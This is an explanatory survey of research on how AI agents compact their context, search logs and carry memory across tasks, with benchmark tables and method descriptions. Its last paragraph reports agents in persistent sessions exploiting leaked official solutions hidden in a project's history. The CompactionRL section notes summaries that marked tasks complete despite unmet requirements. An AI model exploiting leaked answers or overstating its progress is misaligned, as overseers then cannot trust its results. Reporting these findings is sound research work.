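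*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need, and warns that rewriting can change which matters appear settled. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that models tend to overemphasise whatever recurs in the text, even if it has little to do with the next step, and that coding agents often have to look up details again after compaction. One remedy is to train the model to write better summaries, and another is to keep the original text where the agent can search it.

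### Rewarding summaries by what follows

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, train an agent's summaries with the same reward as the rest of its work. Their method is called SUPO:

1. The agent works on a task until its text reaches 95 percent of the window.
2. It drops the latest action and result, which can be very long, and writes a summary of the rest.
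3. It clears its context except for the task and the summary, and carries on.
4. The attempt earns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
5. After eight attempts at the same task, training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failures less likely. This includes the summaries.

The size of the adjustment depends on an attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets the same number, so training penalises a good summary if an unrelated mistake later makes the attempt fail. Training favours good summaries only on average, over many attempts.

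Training excludes attempts that run out of steps or summaries. When Lu and colleagues included them, the agent increasingly finished within a single window, and its success rate on attempts with summaries fell to zero.

In one exercise, given a row of students, the agent had to count the pairs in which the later student is taller, comparing one pair at a time. Before training, its summary included the count so far, 28, but not the next pair to compare, so the agent couldn't resume without recounting. After training, its summary included both the count, 41, and the next pair, (5, 7). It still contained a mistake, because it listed the last pair as (4, 6), although a count of 41 implies (5, 6).

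On 100 held-out research questions, SUPO reached 53 percent accuracy, compared with 39 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning without summaries. Both agents had a window of 64,000 tokens, but SUPO could fill it three times, so part of the gain may come from having more room. In a function-calling test that gave both agents 32,000 tokens in total, SUPO used 4,000 at a time and scored 47.7 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for the ordinary agent, a difference of four problems out of 128. *Beyond the Context Window*, a later version of the work, adds a coding test in which SUPO scored 55 percent with up to ten windows and the ordinary agent scored 48 percent with one.

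### What CompactionRL gained

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the choice of summariser affects an agent's performance. They had GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, fix software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 50.5 percent of the tasks with its own summaries, 49.0 percent with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5 percent with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B.

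Their training method assigns credit more finely than SUPO does. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point, so different words in the same attempt can get different amounts of credit. Credit also fades with distance from the end of the task. Because each stretch between compactions is a separate training example, a simple calculation would treat the end of every stretch as the end of the task and give early work too much credit. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying the credit by

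(γλ)ᴺ,

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches and λ controls how quickly credit fades. If credit halved every 10,000 tokens, for example, a summary followed by 20,000 more would get a quarter of the uncorrected amount.

The table gives success rates in percent, all with compaction on during the test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and the SWE-bench figures are for a sample of 200 tasks.

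| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, but without training the summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

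Training the summaries themselves added less than 2 points on SWE-bench but 4.5 to 7.8 on Terminal-Bench. After training, the smaller model did about as well on SWE-bench as its untrained version had with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The method was also used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window, and it solved 64.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. The CompactionRL agent solved more, 66.4 percent, but its four 80,000-token windows gave it twice as much room in total. When Li and colleagues tested the CompactionRL agent in a single 160,000-token window, it solved only 61.8 percent. The agent therefore learned to work well with compaction, and much of that benefit disappeared when it worked without summaries.

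### Where the summaries failed

Li and colleagues found that the same kinds of error recurred in the poorer summaries. Some recorded that a test had failed but gave the wrong reason. Others described a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or listed a task as complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. In one case, the agent trained without compaction recorded an old database failure as current, even though a later test run had succeeded. It kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

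Training with CompactionRL made poor summaries less common but did not eliminate them. Claude Opus 5 rated summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.30 for the agent trained without compaction and 3.52 for CompactionRL, and the share of ratings of 2 or lower fell from 22.2 to 11.9 percent. *SuffiCE* (2026), which proposes another method of this type, calls such joint training immature because it is hard to get started and generalises poorly.

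### Keeping a log behind the summary

In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) let the summary leave things out because the agent can look them up. Their method, GrepMem, adds a log to SUPO's loop. The name comes from grep, a standard command for printing the lines of a file that match a pattern.

1. Start with the task in the context and in the log.
2. Append every reply and every tool result to both.
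3. When the context nears its limit, write a summary, add it to the log, and reset the context to the task and the summary.
4. From then on, the agent can also search the log whenever it chooses.
5. Continue until the agent answers or runs out of turns, in which case it must answer from its current context.

A search pattern can be a plain word or a regular expression, which can match alternatives and types of character. In one example, the agent's summary names a document about a composer and notes that the birth year still needs checking. The agent searches for either the document's number or the words "born in 19" followed by two digits. The search returns the original line with the year 1931, along with the turn and tool call it came from. The agent can also request just the number of matching lines.

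A search returns ten matches at a time by default, with at most 6,000 characters per response, so a broad search does not refill the context. GrepMem needs no index and no advance plan for organising the memory. Training uses only the final reward, with no separate reward for good summaries or good searches.

### Five strategies in the same window

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model of 9 billion parameters, separately with each of five strategies. The window was always 32,768 tokens.

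| Strategy | When the window fills up | What the agent can look up later |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | it stops | nothing |
| Masking | it replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders | nothing |
| SUPO | it summarises and restarts | nothing |
| MemGPT-style memory | it summarises the oldest messages, but keeps recent ones and a notepad | its stored notes, and all old messages by exact phrase |
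| GrepMem | it summarises and restarts | every old line, by pattern |

In the research test, the agent had to answer three difficult questions at once and had 100,000 documents to search. In two other tests, it had to answer questions about recordings of other agents' work. In one, the agent could search the recording as a file under every strategy. In the other, it read the recording in pieces before it saw any questions. In the last two tests, the agent read a stream of between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and then had to answer 24 questions. The questions were about either exact values or particular entries in a service log, including how many entries met certain conditions.

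The figures are percentages of correct answers after training.

| Strategy | Research | Recordings, as a file | Recordings, streamed | Exact values | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.2 | 38.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Masking | 34.8 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| SUPO | 38.1 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 39.9 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| GrepMem | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |

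### Exact details, causes and changes

The log greatly improved accuracy on questions about exact values and log entries, because the agent couldn't know which of thousands of records it would need, and no summary can hold them all. GrepMem was trained on streams at most six times as long as its window, but it stayed accurate on streams about 30 times as long. The accuracy of masking and SUPO fell towards zero as the streams grew.

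MemGPT-style memory also keeps every old message, so lost information can't explain its score of 50 percent on log entries. GrepMem probably did so much better because it can combine conditions in one pattern and count the individual lines that match, whereas MemGPT-style search accepts only an exact phrase and returns whole batches of lines. MemGPT-style memory did slightly better at looking up a single exact value, which doesn't require combining conditions or counting lines.

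On the streamed recordings, all strategies except ReAct scored within 1.2 points of each other. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. GrepMem scored 43.1 percent on questions about causes, compared with 42.2 percent for SUPO, and 53.6 percent on questions about updated states, compared with 51.7 percent for SUPO. Neither difference was statistically significant.

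The recordings were also fairly short. Of the 189, 124 fit within the window and needed little compression. On the other 65, GrepMem led SUPO by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Longer recordings might therefore have shown a benefit.

GrepMem gained little from its searches of the recordings, though it made about 19 searches per recording and used 869,000 tokens, 2.3 times as many as SUPO. With the records and service logs, it used only 19 percent more tokens than SUPO and less than a third as many as MemGPT-style memory. It also finished those sooner than SUPO because it wrote shorter summaries.

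When every strategy could search the recording as a file, GrepMem's own log added almost nothing. An agent gains little from keeping a private copy of something it can still consult, such as a document on its disk.

### The research task before and after training

After training, GrepMem scored 8.8 points higher than SUPO on the research task. The agent had all three questions from the start, so it could tailor its summaries to them. But it compacted its context about 26 times per episode. If each summary had a 98 percent chance of preserving a particular finding, the finding would remain after all 26 only 59 percent of the time. With a searchable log, the agent can still recover a finding that its summaries have dropped.

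The scores before training complicate this explanation.

| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 18.6 | 34.8 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| SUPO | 45.2 | 38.1 |
| GrepMem | 40.9 | 46.9 |

Before training, SUPO scored 4.3 points higher than GrepMem. Training lowered SUPO's score by 7.1 points and raised GrepMem's by less, so more than half of the change in the gap came from SUPO getting worse. If each strategy is judged by its better score, before or after training, GrepMem leads by only 1.7 points, which is about the standard error of a single run on 828 questions.

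Some of SUPO's decline may be chance. At the previous evaluation, ten training steps earlier, it scored 42.9 percent. GrepMem's final score is 4.0 points higher than that, compared with 8.8 points higher than SUPO's final score. GrepMem's accuracy on log entries also dropped from 97.3 to 88.1 percent between two evaluations during training. Yang and colleagues report one trained model for each strategy, and their confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

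Reinforcement learning does not generally make summaries worse. In earlier experiments by Lu and colleagues, SUPO improved from 31 to 53 percent on single questions from the same collection. Those experiments used a larger model, a window twice as long and training questions from that collection, whereas Yang and colleagues trained on questions from a different source. The untrained GrepMem agent may have scored below SUPO because it had not learned when to search. The result from Yang and colleagues is good evidence that training helps an agent use a log, but much weaker evidence that a log beats the best available summaries on research tasks.

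### Searching by wording or by meaning

A text search finds only passages that contain the agent's exact search terms. If the log mentions a purse and the agent searches for "wallet", the search misses it. Vector search is meant to avoid this by converting each passage into a list of numbers and returning the passages closest to the query in meaning. But it also returns passages on the same topic that don't contain the answer.

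In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared text search with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of five models and four kinds of agent software. When search results went straight into the context, text search was more accurate in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the software saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search was more accurate in five. With OpenAI's Codex software and GPT-5.4, this change alone cut the accuracy of text search from 93.1 to 55.2 percent.

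The advantage of text search was also unstable. A second experiment included the complete histories again, with results going straight into the context, and this time vector search won in five of nine combinations. Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Code scored 55.2 percent with text search in the first experiment and 81.9 percent in the second, in what appears to be the same setting. One of the four kinds of software also gave the agent 15 vector-search results before it began, even in the tests of text search. Sen and colleagues don't claim that text search is better in general, and they expect it to do worse where the evidence is rarely literal, as in scientific synthesis.

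Letting the agent search repeatedly may matter as much as the type of search. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026), an agent makes up to four keyword searches of an unmodified chat log. It can change its keywords after each search, restrict the dates and read the messages around a match. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 58.2 percent over six tests, compared with 48.8 for a single keyword search and 53.2 for the best system that organised the conversations in advance. The scores for the other systems come from an earlier paper. The agent scored only 8.8 percent on questions that required combining facts, some of them out of date, so access to the whole record was not enough for it to identify which facts still held.

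An agent can also select old text without summarizing it or deliberately searching for it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) selects text using a graph of links between earlier messages and a comparison of their words. On conversations that reveal a task bit by bit, this method scored 10.0 points higher than summaries with one model and 30.8 points higher with another, with contexts that averaged under 100 tokens.

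### A log that keeps growing

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model. Both the model and its context window are small. Some current agents have windows of up to a million tokens, which could hold even the longest test stream. Such an agent would compact less often, though it might still have trouble reading so much text accurately.

Storage is a minor problem for text. At four bytes per token, the longest stream takes about 4 MB, and an agent that recorded that much every day would accumulate 1.4 GB a year. But finding the right line becomes harder as the log grows. GrepMem lists matches from oldest to newest, so if a setting has changed 50 times, its current value is at the end of the fifth page. The agent can skip ahead because each response begins with the total number of matches, but it has to infer that it needs the latest value.

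A complete log also keeps any password or personal detail that passes through the context. Yang and colleagues recommend access controls and rules on how long to keep data, and note that other memory systems raise the same concern. An agent that deletes old entries under such rules no longer has a lossless record.

### Adding learned memory to a summary

Search helps only if the agent detects that something is missing. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies extra information automatically after every compaction. A separate network takes the old context and the new summary as input and produces up to 4,096 "soft tokens", which are vectors that the language model processes in the same way as words but that don't correspond to any actual words.

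The language model itself stays frozen. The memory network first learns to produce soft tokens from which the model can repeat a passage of text. It then learns to make the model respond as it would with its full history. Training minimises the average of

D(q ‖ p),

where p is the model's prediction of the next token given the full history, and q is its prediction given the summary and the soft tokens. This is similar to DIBS, which looked for a compressed state that would reproduce an expert's actions. Here the expert is the same model before compaction.

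Xia and colleagues tested this on 92 questions about large collections of documents, where a good answer had to include the main points and cite the right sources. Adding soft tokens to a summary raised the citation score from 57.0 to 61.0, while adding the same amount of extra text left it at 56.9. The proportion of main points the answers covered barely changed. The full documents averaged 96,872 tokens, and the summary with its soft tokens took up about 5 percent as much space.

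The soft tokens also helped working agents. With Qwen3.8-27B, the average score over five runs on a test of business workflows rose from 35.5 to 45.3. The gains on command-line tasks are less certain. Two models improved by 4.5 and 3.3 points in a single run each, or four and three tasks out of 89. On those tasks and in web research, the agents received 18 to 30 percent fewer repeated tool results and made 25 to 50 percent fewer tool errors. All of these agents could retrieve their exact history with or without soft tokens, so the tokens provided a benefit that access to the history alone did not.

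The reported resource use excludes running the memory network, which has between 1.5 and 1.9 billion parameters. A person also can't read soft tokens to check what the agent remembers. Like HCAM's stored chunks, soft tokens could become outdated if a lifelong agent kept training its language model, whereas its text log would still be readable.

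## Memory carried across many tasks while the world changes

Summaries and logs help an agent finish one long task. An agent can also carry lessons from one task to the next, such as a rule that worked, a script or a warning. Many agents now save these lessons in files that outlast the session, but a high score alone does not show that the files help. Lorica points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) that an agent can solve 95 percent of its tasks without improving.

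A fair test of memory runs the same agent twice on the same tasks in the same order, once keeping its memory throughout and once with the memory erased before every task. The difference in performance is the memory's contribution, which can be negative.

Suppose an agent that answers questions about a shop's database discovers that the prices are in cents. If it never writes this down, or writes it in a file that it doesn't open next time, it does no better than an agent without memory. It may also read the note after the shop has switched to euros, and divide correct prices by 100. It then does worse than an agent without the note, which would have checked the units.

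An agent can also have the right note and reason badly from it. To check for this, *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) includes a baseline that receives exactly the relevant past sessions.

### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares keeping an agent's memory with wiping it on ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The stream contains 25 rules with eight puzzles each. Each rule appears in short bursts separated by about 30 other puzzles. The agent can recognise a returning rule by its label, but the grid is always new, so it cannot reuse an old answer.

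A wrong answer costs 1, and so does a demonstration of the rule. The agent may use up to eight of each per puzzle, and an unsolved puzzle costs the full 16. The share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*),

where U is the average percentage of this budget that the agent spends with its memory, and U₀ is the percentage it spends when its memory is wiped. U* is the cost with a perfect memory, which pays the usual price for the first puzzle of each rule and nothing afterwards.

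For example, if the agent without memory spends 40 percent on every puzzle, an agent with perfect memory would average 40/8 = 5 percent. An agent that spends 40 percent the first time and 20 percent on each return averages 22.5 percent, so its L is 17.5/35 = 0.5.

After the stream ends, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles with the old rules and 100 with rules it has never seen. The table shows the fraction of the wiped agent's spending that each kind of memory saved.

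| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5-9B, old rules | Qwen3.5-9B, new rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, old rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, replayed automatically | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Demonstrations and a tested program per rule, rerun automatically | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Whatever notes it chooses to write | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Notes, with instructions to save and reuse tested programs | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
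| Retrained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

When both models wrote their own notes, the notes saved less than a simple cache of demonstrations did. Programs saved more than sets of examples, though they record a rule in a far more condensed form. But no form of stored text or code measurably helped with new rules, even though all the rules are built from the same 160 basic functions.

Only retraining helped there. Between puzzles, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate the replies of GLM, the stronger model. Afterwards Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before. Part of this gain came from learning to use the agent software, since untrained Qwen had solved 18 new puzzles with the software and 31 in a plain loop without it. The retrained model also had a teacher, unlike the note-writing agents in the table. In a separate test where GLM wrote the notes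 and both models had the instructions, Qwen saved 0.34 on old rules but still nothing measurable on new ones.

### Lessons missing from the files or from the prompt

Lenton and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna in three agent programs, read what each had stored, and found that none had kept the demonstrations it had paid for. prime-agent carried an entry over to later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which the model never did. openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. hermes-agent loaded its stored skills every time a rule returned, but they contained only general advice.

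These agents had therefore never stored the lesson in a usable form. Asking them to store information liberally after every puzzle raised the saving on old rules to 0.42 for prime-agent, but the changes for the other two were within the noise. Telling them to write, test and store a program for each rule raised the saving to between 0.62 and 0.72 for all three. The software could evidently carry lessons between sessions, but the models did not identify what was worth storing.

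GLM had a different problem in prime-agent. It stored a rule in words for every puzzle type, but the software showed it only six entries per session and picked them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns to a puzzle type (26 percent), about the same as the 24 percent expected from picking six of 25 rules at random. Storing more notes would have lowered the odds, but looking up the rule by the puzzle's label would have solved the problem.

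These results may understate what prime-agent can do, because some of its built-in skills failed to load during the tests. Most of the experiments also used small models on the easiest set of ARC puzzles. The rules in this stream never change, so a stored lesson cannot become false.

### What a model chooses to write down

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) addresses a problem for its model Claude, which must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account of the study in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), including an experiment with the game Pokémon Red. Each model had a folder for notes, and Anthropic compared the folders after about 10,000 steps.

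| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413, in 225 folders | 10: nine in two folders, and one at the top |
| Contents | every battle, item and character it met | current goals, routes, plans and tested rules |
| Badges won | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 treated everything as potentially useful. Its detailed notes kept going out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more effort managing them. At around step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

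Fable 5 left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. It wrote down conclusions it would otherwise have had to work out again. After seven failed attempts to catch an easy Pokémon, for instance, it noted that changing the timing of the button presses had worked.

The contrast does not show that the smaller folder caused the better result, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have got further even without notes. Giving each model the other's folder, or emptying both folders, would be a better test.

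Anthropic ran a more controlled experiment on a task from *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a benchmark with hidden regularities that an agent can discover only through experience. Claude answered questions about a database, each in a new session. After each question, it learned the correct answer and could write a note. When Anthropic told the models to record only their failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory. They did better when told in general terms that a memory folder was available.

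The older Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. According to 机器之心, telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses about past mistakes nearly doubled its score. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, which appears to be the same result. So a note can go unused either because the software hides it or because the agent never looks.

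Notes meant to condense documents can also end up longer than the documents themselves. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude turned documents into a wiki, a set of linked pages it could consult later. For one collection of 10 documents totalling 115 KB, it wrote 68 pages totalling 203 KB. But on questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several files, Claude met 87 percent of the marking criteria with a wiki and 73 percent with search alone.

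### Streams of related and unrelated tasks

A lesson can help only if a later task needs it, so *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls how the tasks in a stream are related. In its "compositional" streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. Its "naive" streams don't guarantee this. The tasks cover coding, research and language understanding.

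Differences between memory designs were clearer in the compositional streams than in the naive ones, where the designs were hard to tell apart. In the naive streams and on tasks held back until afterwards, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. A benchmark built from a sequence of unrelated tasks may therefore show that a memory does little harm, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent learns.

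Differences in score can be small, as on one naive stream from the ScienceWorld simulator. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*, a third-party leaderboard, lists a success rate of 64.4 percent for ReAct, which appears to be the agent without memory. MemProbe, a design by Shu and colleagues that filters out unreliable experiences before storing lessons, reached 66.7 percent. Two other memory systems, ReMem and ExpRAG, scored 59.3 and 58.9 percent. But ExpRAG came first on the leaderboard's second measure of success, with 67.8 percent, so the ranking depends on the measure.

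The best listed accuracy for Shu and colleagues' coding tasks is 66.7 percent on a compositional stream and 44.5 percent on a naive one. Comparing these scores would be misleading because the streams differ in their tasks as well as in how those tasks are related. Measuring how much the agent gained from memory would require running it without memory on each stream.

*ContinualSkillBench* reports more favourable results for connected tasks. It has five domains, each with 100 subtasks ordered by difficulty and by opportunities to reuse skills. Working through the subtasks in sequence generally improved performance, though the gains varied widely between models and domains.

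### When the facts are reversed

A lesson that the agent has stored and retrieved correctly can still mislead it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that must choose a tool for each type of task. The tool that works changes without warning. The correct choices are stable at first, then drift slightly, then reverse completely, and finally return to the original ones. The experiment had 50 runs of 160 tasks each. The table gives the share of tasks solved during the full reversal.

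| Rule for old entries | Success |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.210 |
| Replace an entry when a different choice succeeds | 0.210 |
| Keep no memory at all | 0.309 |
| Clear the whole memory after detecting failure | 0.796 |
| Clear the whole memory at each change, with advance knowledge of the changes | 0.812 |
| Retire an entry when new evidence contradicts it (TEPA) | 0.950 |

Memory that only accumulated was worse than none, because the agent kept following advice that had been right before the reversal. Preferring recent entries did not help either. The rule in the second row fails because it depends on a new success, and an agent that keeps choosing the old tool is unlikely to find one. Clearing everything worked much better, but it throws away entries that are still true.

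TEPA files each entry under a key, such as a type of task, and counts how often later evidence supports it (s) or contradicts it (f). It estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be far too slow for an entry with a long record of success. With 20 supporting observations, q falls below 0.3 only after 49 contradictions. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once there are at least three outcomes. If the recent window covers three outcomes, two failures are enough. Zhou and colleagues found that a longer window slowed adaptation.

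A retired entry moves to an archive. The agent no longer sees it when choosing an action, but it can return to use if the old conditions come back. Without retirement, TEPA's success after the reversal dropped to 0.211. Repeating the test with real files and software tools gave nearly the same results.

These experiments used fixed programs in place of a language model. A language model might notice that a remembered tool keeps failing and try another, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real agents. According to Zhou and colleagues, old entries do net harm when the chance of retrieving a false entry, times the chance of following it, exceeds the benefit from entries that are still true. If an agent retrieves a false entry half of the time and follows it 40 percent of the time, the harm is 0.2, so memory is worthwhile only if its true entries add more than 20 percentage points.

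TEPA also did not always make memory worthwhile. In a test where user preferences reversed, a version that retires old preferences and checks new entries before using them succeeded 87.2 percent of the time after the reversal, compared with 13.8 percent for memory that kept everything. But an agent without memory succeeded 83.7 percent of the time, and over the whole stream the difference between this agent and the TEPA version was indistinguishable from zero.

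Overwriting the old value, a much simpler rule than TEPA, is sometimes enough. In a test where the stream stated each new fact outright, a real language model answered 89 percent of the questions correctly with either method, and 58 percent when everything was kept. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4 percent. TEPA also needs to recognise when two entries are about the same thing, which is easy for a preference with a fixed name and hard for free-form advice.

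### Checking notes against the world

An agent can also find false notes by comparing them with a record of what happened. Anthropic calls such a review between sessions "dreaming". In one Pokémon run, Claude noted that a building stood east of a mountain when it stood to the west, so Claude believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell down a ledge onto the road it had come from three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then had Claude compare its notes with the session records. Claude found the mistake, rewrote the note and reached the city in a new attempt.

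This is one example, and the note was false from the start rather than out of date. The review worked because the original record still existed, but an old record cannot show that the world has changed since. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the agent that writes the notes also queries the environment. In one database task, an agent without memory made seven queries and failed. It succeeded in nine queries with notes based only on past attempts, and in two with notes checked against the database. Memory can still help when conditions change. On a version of Continual Learning Bench with changing conditions, adding memory raised the pass rate from 39 to 70 percent and cut the average number of queries from 8.8 to 5.6.

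In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent kept all its knowledge as scripts and notes in a directory. When the task changed, every model tested put new knowledge in a separate part of the memory instead of reconciling it with the old. The paper reports that outdated memory then hurt performance, and that the problem could be fixed.

### Training without resets

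Errors in a saved script can be harder to notice than errors in a written fact. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts that stopped after 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether the list was complete. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2 percent of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 86.7 percent with scripts that checked for missing records. The tasks may also have differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

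Their main experiment compares fresh sessions with persistent ones, in which the conversation and files carry over. Agents worked through up to 20 tasks on a simulated smartphone or up to 40 software problems from the same project. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in both kinds of session, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower in persistent sessions. Success also varied more between runs in persistent sessions for nearly every combination of model and test. All three models produced 20 to 60 percent less output in persistent sessions, partly because they reused earlier information and partly because DeepSeek in particular made hasty edits.

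Keeping more of the old text worsened results. With a million-token window, scores on the software problems were lower than in fresh sessions by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus and 15.1 for DeepSeek.

Froger and colleagues then trained an open model, Muse Glimmer-30B, in persistent sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, works as follows:

1. Let the untrained model work until it has built up a history of about 100,000 tokens, including its mistakes and summaries.
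2. Freeze this history and have the model attempt the next six tasks eight times.
3. Reward each task mainly for its own result, with a weight of 0.85, and give the average result of the later tasks a weight of 0.15.

If the model solves a task and then three of the next five, the reward for the first task is about 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94. If a bad script causes it to solve only one of the five, the reward for the first task is 0.88.

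The table shows success rates in percent, including on software problems, though the training used only smartphone tasks.

| Training | Smartphone search, persistent | Smartphone actions, persistent | Software, fresh | Software, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 84.4 | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks in fresh sessions | 87.9 | 82.1 | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 41.3 |
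| Six tasks in a row, starting fresh | 90.1 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history (Seq-RL) | 92.5 | 86.3 | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Ordinary training in fresh sessions did not help the agent in persistent ones. Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. Adding sequences of tasks raised accuracy by about a point or less, but it cut the agent's output by 21 to 41 percent. Rewarding the agent on one task for success on later ones made little difference.

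Seq-RL reduced the harm from carrying old experience, but the model did no better in persistent sessions than in fresh ones, and on software it still did 6 points worse. These tasks were not designed so that experience from one would help with another, so there may have been little to gain.

The one exception was a pilot run, excluded from Froger and colleagues' results, in which a configuration error left the official solutions to the software problems in a hidden part of the project's history. Agents in persistent sessions found them during the early tasks and solved every problem from the third task on. Agents in fresh sessions never exploited the error, because each reset erased what they had discovered.
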